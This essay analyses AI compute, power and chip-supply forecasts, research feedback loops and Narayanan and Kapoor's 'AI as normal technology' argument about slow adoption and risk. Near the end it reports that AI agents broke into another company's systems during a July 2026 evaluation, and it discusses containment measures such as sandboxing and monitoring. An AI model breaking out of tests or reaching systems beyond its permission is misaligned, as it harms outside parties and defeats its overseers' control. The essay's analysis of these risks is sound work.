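Developers who still have to order a large turbine can no longer realistically build a gas power station in under two years, although Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that this was possible. GE Vernova's backlog of 116 gigawatts (GW) is more than four times the gas capacity that the United States added in an average year between 2000 and 2010.

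*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that the three largest turbine makers are raising production and that an Italian competitor is returning to the American market. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, or roughly 11% a year. The company's executives think high demand for turbines could last through 2035, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026). If they are right, new factories are a fairly safe investment, but buyers may face long waits for years.

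AI companies can often get power sooner than other buyers because they can afford to pay more. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has a capacity of about 1.1 GW. At the 2024 price of $900 per kilowatt, a gas plant of that size would cost about $1 billion. Paying three times as much for the plant would add less than 6% to the cost of the site, a small expense compared with leaving the chips idle for a year. However, higher bids mostly change which buyers get turbines first, and the total supply grows only when manufacturers add capacity.

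### Colossus and Abilene

The AI company xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. One to two years is more typical, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. By September 2024 the site had 100,000 H100s, the most widely used AI chip at the time. Each chip and its supporting equipment needed 1,700 watts, for a total of about 170 megawatts.

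The local grid could not supply that much power in time, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines. A 150-megawatt grid connection followed in spring 2025. The turbines let xAI use most of the chips about eight months earlier than it could have with grid power alone.

The data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, is several times larger. Its developer, Crusoe, planned to reach 1.2 GW by 2026, about two years after work began. Epoch AI tracks the site's computing power in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

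| Date | Computing power at Abilene, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | None |
| September 2025 | 130,000 |
| December 2025 | 250,000 |
| May 2026 | 510,000 |
| November 2026 (projected in mid-2026) | 1 million |

Half the site was therefore working by May 2026, and the projection for the other half still met Crusoe's date.

Epoch AI argued in an article on lead times that growth would slow because larger data centres take longer to build. One example was Hyperion, a Meta data centre of more than 1.5 GW that was then due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI later projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents running by January 2028. Size has not yet slowed construction as much as the article suggested, although Hyperion still has to meet its new date.

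### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the computing power used to train the largest AI model could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. It would need the equivalent of almost 20 million Nvidia H100 chips and about 6 GW of power.

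Epoch AI examined four possible limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and the time signals take to pass through a model and between chips. It concluded that such a training run would probably be feasible, and that electricity would run short first, then chips.

Epoch AI's forecast for electricity already looks too low. North American AI data centres had about 3 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI's central estimate was that US capacity would grow by 47% a year. That implies about 9.5 GW at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by then. Some of that capacity may be abroad, but the two companies together could have as much as Epoch AI had expected for the whole country. The earlier forecast was deliberately conservative, since it assumed that power supply would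 grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts predicted.

The forecast for chips has been more accurate. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30–100% a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a chip of a given size gets 1.35 times as fast each year, in line with the historical trend, production has grown by about 85% a year, which is within the forecast range.

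One company might have enough chips for the 2030 training run well before 2030. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If this means 12 GW, and each H100-equivalent needs 550 watts, as Dean assumed for that year, OpenAI would have about 22 million H100-equivalents. But it would have to use almost all of them for that run and stop serving its customers.

### What *AI 2027* assumed

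Dean built the hardware forecast from two growth rates. Chips of a given size would become 1.35 times as fast each year, and packaging and memory would limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year. Multiplying these gives about 2.2-fold growth a year, which Dean rounded to 2.25.

In the table below, the 2025 world total is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OpenAI figure is based on year-end estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), assuming steady growth between them.

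| | *AI 2027* | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 17.1 million |
| World AI computing power, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 44 million at recent growth rates |
| Leading company's average computing power, 2025 | 1 million | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ (largest known) |

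The estimate for late 2026 assumes 2.6-fold growth over the year, the rate Epoch AI reported in November. The amount in use may be lower, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery, and companies may need more time to install them.

The main discrepancy is in training, where the largest known run was about an eighth of the size that *AI 2027* forecast. Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so a larger one may exist.

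This difference probably explains why two reviews disagree. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, found that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside review of 53 predictions, found that increases in computing power were mostly behind schedule. The chips arrived roughly on time, but no company is known to have used as many for one training run as the scenario predicted.

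OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve customers. In 2024, most of its research and development spending went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

The shortage has continued even though the forecasts were met. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Growth in AI computing power could slow after 2027. Dean expected AI chips to use so much of TSMC's output by then that wafer supply would limit growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year, or about 1.7-fold a year in computing power with the same improvement in chip speed. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that growth in training computing power will become three to four times slower after 2027–2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers continued exponential growth feasible, but lists shortages of chips or energy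 and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Money may become a tighter limit than it has been. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by five large technology companies was about to exceed the cash their businesses generate. The companies can borrow the difference, but only while lenders expect AI to be profitable.

### Faster progress on the same chips

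In a software feedback loop, AI systems do the work of AI researchers and make AI software more efficient. The same chips can then run more or better AI systems, which find the next improvement sooner, without anyone having to build a new chip factory or power station.

The loop speeds up only if improvements do not become too hard to find. Suppose AI systems take 12 months to double the efficiency of their software, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the loop slows down.

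Dean's table for *AI 2027* assumes that AI research moves at four times its normal speed in the first quarter of 2027 and 2,000 times by the last quarter, a 500-fold increase. Over the same period, the leading company's computing power only slightly more than doubles, from 7 to 15 million H100-equivalents. The share it uses for experiments rises from 14% to 35%, so computing power for experiments grows about fivefold.

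### If experiments need computing power

Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. A thousand times as many AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips. This matters less if extra thought can easily replace experiments.

Economists describe this with a production function. In the version below, research labour and computing power both start at 1 and have equal weight:

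research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When it is above 1, labour can replace computing power fairly easily. When it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits output, however much there is of the other. The table compares an elasticity of 2 (ρ = ½) with an elasticity of ½ (ρ = −1).

| Labour | Computing power | Output with easy substitution | Output with hard substitution |
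|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1 million | 1 | About 250,000 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 34 | 4.9 |

With easy substitution, 100 times as much labour raises output 30-fold without any new chips. With hard substitution, output never quite doubles, even with a million times as much labour. Raising it further requires more computing power. The last row adds about one year's growth in computing power, at the recent rate for new chips.

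Evidence on how easily research labour can substitute for computing power is weak. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In its basic model, labour and computing power were substitutes. In a second model, which allowed for experiments needing more computing power as the best AI models grew, they were complements, so a shortage of computing power would hold research back. No company in the data had increased its research labour 100-fold while its computing power stayed the same, so using either result to predict a feedback loop means extrapolating far beyond the data.

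AI Futures Project also thinks that the computing power available for experiments limits the benefits of faster coding. Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI had doubled their coding speed, but AI Futures Project concluded that, for this reason, AI research as a whole had sped up by much less. This evidence is indirect, since staff may misjudge their own speed. In an earlier randomised trial by the evaluator METR, open-source programmers took longer when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

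### Choosing better experiments

AI researchers might need less computing power if they chose better experiments. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research judgement in language models, describes this ability as a "compute efficiency multiplier". A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others learn from two needs about half as much computing power to make the same progress.

If labour is 100 and computing power is 1, doubling efficiency in this way would raise output in the production function above from 1.98 to about 3.9 when labour and computing power are hard to substitute for each other. About nine months of growth in new chips, at 2.5-fold a year, would have the same effect.

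Researchers can save a lot of computing power by dropping badly chosen experiments, but the savings shrink once most of the remaining experiments are necessary. Researchers also have to test methods at full size, because some that work on small models fail on large ones. Even so, AI progress can speed up while the number of chips stays fixed.

### Are AI forecasters more careful about supply?

AI forecasters have accounted for supply constraints far more explicitly than the nanotechnology forecasters, who mostly expected self-copying machines to remove such constraints. Epoch AI and Dean estimated separate limits for packaging, memory and wafers. Epoch AI also considered transformers, transmission lines and queues for grid connections.

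AI forecasts differ less from the fusion plans. In 1976, ERDA's planners gave each machine a budget and a construction time, but left almost no time to learn from one before starting the next. AI forecasters have an advantage because they are predicting more of something that companies already make. They can also check their figures every quarter, while the fusion planners had to wait years for a new machine.

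AI forecasters are less careful about what happens after AI takes over research. Dean calls the forecast of chip production "informed" but describes the section on how companies would use their chips as "a best guess". That section says computing power for experiments will become "an increasingly important bottleneck", yet research in the scenario speeds up 500-fold in about nine months. Scenarios in which AI later builds robots and factories leave out even more practical constraints.

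If extra AI researchers cannot easily substitute for computing power, then with the equal weights used above, a fivefold increase in computing power for experiments could raise research output at most about tenfold. AI researchers would also have to become 50 times as efficient with their experiments to reach 500-fold. They would have to double their efficiency about every seven weeks to do that within the nine months that *AI 2027* allows. If extra researchers can easily substitute for computing power, they could make up much of the difference without such a large gain in efficiency.

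## Does slow adoption of AI limit its risks?

Slow adoption limits some AI risks. Mass job losses, for example, can happen only after many employers have changed how they work. Slow adoption gives much less protection against cyberattacks, which a few skilled users can carry out, and none against an accident inside an AI company before it releases a model.

The best-known argument that slow adoption limits AI's risks is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" by comparison with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do so. Because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use rather than its development, they expect slow adoption to give society time to adapt even if models improve very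 quickly.

### From better models to changed workplaces

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new technology to its effects into four stages:

1. Researchers invent methods and models with new abilities.
2. Companies turn the models into products, such as the coding agents that programmers use.
3. People try the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Organisations change their jobs, procedures and rules to suit the technology, and governments may have to change laws.

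An AI company can speed up the first stage on its own, but the fourth depends on thousands of other organisations. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said that this last stage takes decades. He thought it had not really started, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

The main historical example of slow adoption is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, kept everything else, and gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and arranged the machines along a production line. This required new buildings, training and ways of hiring, which companies had to work out by trial and error. Electricity had little visible effect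 on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

Unlike electricity, AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". A company deploys a feature by making it available, but diffusion requires people to use it often and for something that matters. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has removed one source of delay, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster.

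### Hospitals and the sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill people or ruin lives. They earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complicated models are harder to test, because nobody can foresee all the conditions in which they will run.

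For example, Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to warn doctors when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, this predicted sepsis well because doctors give antibiotics to patients they believe have it. The tool therefore got credit for "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already recognized. The patients who most needed the warning were those whose sepsis nobody had noticed, and they would have no such prescription.

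This is good evidence that hospitals should adopt AI slowly, but weaker evidence that they will, because hospitals were using the tool on real patients before the fault became clear. Doctors do seem to have been more cautious with chatbots. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who used it to help with diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

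### Fast and slow adoption in 2026

AI's effects on the whole economy have so far been modest. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) observed in May that US economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had looked easy to automate.

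Some individual projects have gone very fast. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. One engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude, which worked through about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day.

Use and spending have also grown quickly. More than a billion people now use AI. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier ("OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen", The Next Web, November 2026). Growth may have slowed since then. At the end of November, the company's revenue was reportedly about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier ("OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...", Fortune, December 2026).

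The number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. This use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI saved people about a quarter of their time in the hours they used it. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, according to figures Todd collected. If it still saved a quarter of the time, productivity would be about 1.4% higher than without AI. That gain is worth a large sum of money, but economists could easily miss it in a few years of national statistics.

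Access does not guarantee use, even when the product is free to the user and a school recommends it. "One Click Away" (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) reports a randomised trial, in 18 Tennessee middle schools, of the online learning service Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can teach a student who wants its help. It does show that a school may have to change its lessons, not just its software, to benefit from an AI tutor.

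Bun and the Tennessee schools fit the same explanation. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that works for its users. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job before AI. Speeding up one part of a job helps much less if the other parts take as long as before:

| Share of the project that is coding | Whole project if coding is 10 times as fast | Whole project if coding is 100 times as fast |
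|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.4 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| Nine-tenths | 5.3 times as fast | 9.2 times as fast |

A rewrite like Bun's belongs near the second row because the old program already defined what the new one had to do, and engineers could compare the two. A company that wants software for a new purpose has no old version to copy, so its project is closer to the first row.

### Integration costs since the 1980s

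Expert systems failed to last at many companies, largely because of the work that remained after the prototype was built. AI can now do much of that work, but some of it depends on decisions that only the company can make.

| Cost in the 1980s | What AI can now do | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting knowledge from specialists | Supply most of what is in books and manuals | Explain habits and exceptions that nobody wrote down |
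| Writing and changing the program | Most of the coding | Decide what the program is for |
| Connecting it to company data | Write the connecting software and read old documents | Give permission, and collect missing records |
| Testing | Write and run tests that have a clear right answer | Judge cases that have no single right answer |
| Replacing developers who leave | Read and explain unfamiliar code | Keep somebody who can answer for the results |
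| Persuading people to use it | Make the program easier to use | Change jobs, training and incentives |

The effort of maintenance has probably fallen the most. XCON's maintainers trained for about a year, whereas a coding agent can start work on an unfamiliar program immediately. If a new product makes an old rule wrong, the agent can find the rule, look for others that depend on it, and test the correction.

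Specialist knowledge is also easier to acquire, though less so than it looks. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, meaning that employees act on it without having written it down. AI developers may have to learn this knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. Privacy law and commercial secrecy also limit what companies will share with them. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous software writer theahura (2026) proposes getting around this by paying people to record themselves doing a job and then training AI on the recordings. This could work well for jobs that look similar everywhere, but a company would still have to agree to the recording.

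Accountability has barely changed, so a company is still responsible if its AI system approves a bad loan or deletes customers' data. Someone therefore has to understand the system well enough to release it, and faster coding gives that person more to check. Narayanan expects work in many fields to shift from building systems to evaluating them.

Checking an AI system's work takes more effort than it did in the 1980s. A rule-based program gives the same answer to the same case until somebody changes a rule, but a language model may not. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that completes 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds on the same 70%, a company can safely give it those tasks. If it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody has to check everything it does, and it would complete ten tasks in a row only about 3% of the time. His team found that the capability of AI agents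 from three leading companies rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

AI could therefore ease two of the four main causes of abandonment in Gill's survey, the loss of developers and the difficult handover to maintenance. It would help less when users reject a system, as the Tennessee students in effect did, and not at all when a company's priorities change. Adoption should be faster than it was for expert systems, but it will probably remain slow where the main difficulty is agreeing on who is allowed to do what.

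### How much deployment does each risk need?

Economic effects add up across many organisations. If 1% of companies reorganise their work around AI, the economy gets roughly 1% of the eventual gain. Some harms are different because a single success is enough to cause them. Suppose a new model gives each attacker a 1% chance of breaking into a power company. If 100 attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance would be the same even if no employer had yet changed any jobs because of AI.

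The table sorts risks by how many people or organisations have to use AI before the harm can happen.

| Who has to use AI | Examples | Effect of slow adoption by organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Many organisations | Job losses across an occupation, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance | Delays the harm and leaves time to respond |
| Many individuals | Unhealthy attachment to AI companions, delusions that a flattering chatbot encourages | Little, because people can start using a chatbot at home |
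| A few capable users | Cyberattacks, fraud, help with biological weapons | Little, and it may weaken defences |
| Only the developer | Agents that break out of a test, self-improvement that nobody monitors | None |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for the risks in the first row, which they consider more important than catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They include some accidents among them, such as a fault in an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device. Such a fault could destroy a huge amount of data, but only after one agent had become that common.

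The second row is a partial exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They write that the popularity of AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis" surprised most observers. Chatbots caused these problems without any company or government having to reorganise first.

Misuse by a few people is a larger exception. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, writing in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

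Slow adoption can even make misuse more dangerous, because many defenders are slow organisations. A criminal can try a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may need months to approve it, connect it to its systems and repair the faults the model finds. If the attacker needs one month and the hospital needs 18, the hospital is exposed for 17 months. If a model with stronger hacking skills comes out every six months, the hospital never catches up. Kapoor and Narayanan say hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

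Biological weapons are harder to make than malicious software because an attacker has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment, and learn practical skills that are difficult to pick up from text. These requirements slow an attacker much as practical constraints slow a manufacturer. They also give governments places to intervene, for instance by making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. But a weapon has to work only once and needs no supply chain, customers or profit, so the constraints are weaker than those on a commercial product.

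The last kind of risk can arise even if no one outside the company uses the AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation (METR, August 2026, "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...").

The original argument largely overlooked this possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that an AI system would have to behave well in unimportant jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. They imagined a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything dangerous. This fairly describes how a cautious customer buys a product. However, a developer may give a new model powerful tools to find out what it can do, so the first test can itself be dangerous.

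### If AI improves itself

Most critics accept that AI has spread fairly slowly so far, but doubt that this will continue once AI can do AI research. Thompson finds the normal-technology view persuasive about the economy up to now, but notes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successors by 2028.

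Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had written so little about self-improvement. They replied in their 2025 guide that the main obstacles to powerful AI are outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

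Narayanan qualified the argument more openly in his 2026 keynote. The original essay had concluded that AI's effects would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In the keynote, he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. He still does not expect such a breakthrough to put everyone out of work suddenly. New medicines, for instance, often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of people, and a smarter AI would not make patients' bodies respond sooner.

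Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect AI's benefits to arrive gradually, but a weaker reason to expect the same of its harms. Medical trials take a long time partly because doctors must show that a treatment is safe and works in almost everyone. Someone who wants to cause damage can skip the safety tests and does not need permission. An AI system pursuing a goal its developers did not intend would also avoid most of these legal and organisational obstacles, though it would still face physical ones, such as a lack of laboratories or robots.

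Narayanan also doubts that AI can soon replace human researchers, because it is much better at tasks with answers that a computer can check. He accepts that self-improvement might soon make AI much faster and more efficient, but considers creativity a bigger barrier. AI solved a major open mathematics problem about two months after the speech, which weakens his claim about creativity. The result still fits his distinction between tasks, because mathematicians can check a proof. AI research includes both kinds of task, since anyone can measure whether a program runs faster, but choosing which question to study requires judgement.

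According to theahura, the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it does, the fourth stage could become much shorter. A new company staffed by AI would have no old jobs to change, just as a new factory could be designed for electricity from the start. Competitors would then have to adapt or lose customers. Narayanan responds that people should not allow AI to own companies or hire and fire employees, whatever its goals. That policy is reasonable, but it is a reason to expect slow adoption only if governments enforce it.

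Even forecasters who disagree about timing take AI self-improvement seriously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) asked two of them how likely it was that an explosion in AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. Ege Erdil, who does not expect full automation of work until about 2040, put it at around 20%.

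### Control without slow adoption

The best normal-technology answer to these critics is that an AI system's abilities are different from its power to act. This argument does not depend on slow adoption. A very capable system can do serious damage only if it can reach money, computers, laboratories or people, and its owners can restrict that access. Engineers already know how to give a program only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and have it stop automatically when something goes wrong.

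These methods would work even if the developer failed to give the AI the right goals. They also protect against human attackers, who can use AI but still have to get past the same locks and filters. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders have some advantages. Developers can examine the inside of their models, and software companies can search their own code for faults before criminals do.

History gives this some support. For years, free tools called fuzzers have found faults in programs by feeding them unexpected inputs, on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers became an ordinary part of defence even though criminals could use them too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were not painless, and recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down major websites. The comparison is also limited, because a fuzzer only finds faults, whereas an AI agent can also exploit them and decide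 what to attack next.

Restricting access to AI models may not be a good alternative. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best private ones. If so, keeping a dangerous ability private gives hospitals and power companies only a few months to improve their defences. This is a strong objection to relying on secrecy alone, but it does not apply to accidents during development, which restrictions on release would neither cause nor prevent.

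The argument is weakest in assuming that companies will apply the controls. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without perfecting its goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The break-in of July 2026 counts against that claim because it happened at a company with plenty of money and expertise, though it does not show that control is impossible. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thought the incident underlined the need for much better evaluation and "sandboxing" (isolating a program from outside systems).

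Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their longest work on safety since the original essay. They offer it as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Kapoor and some of the *AI 2027* team had already found some agreement about risks inside AI developers. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), which they wrote together, calls for independent audits, more openness from AI companies, and measures to prevent self-improvement that nobody monitors.
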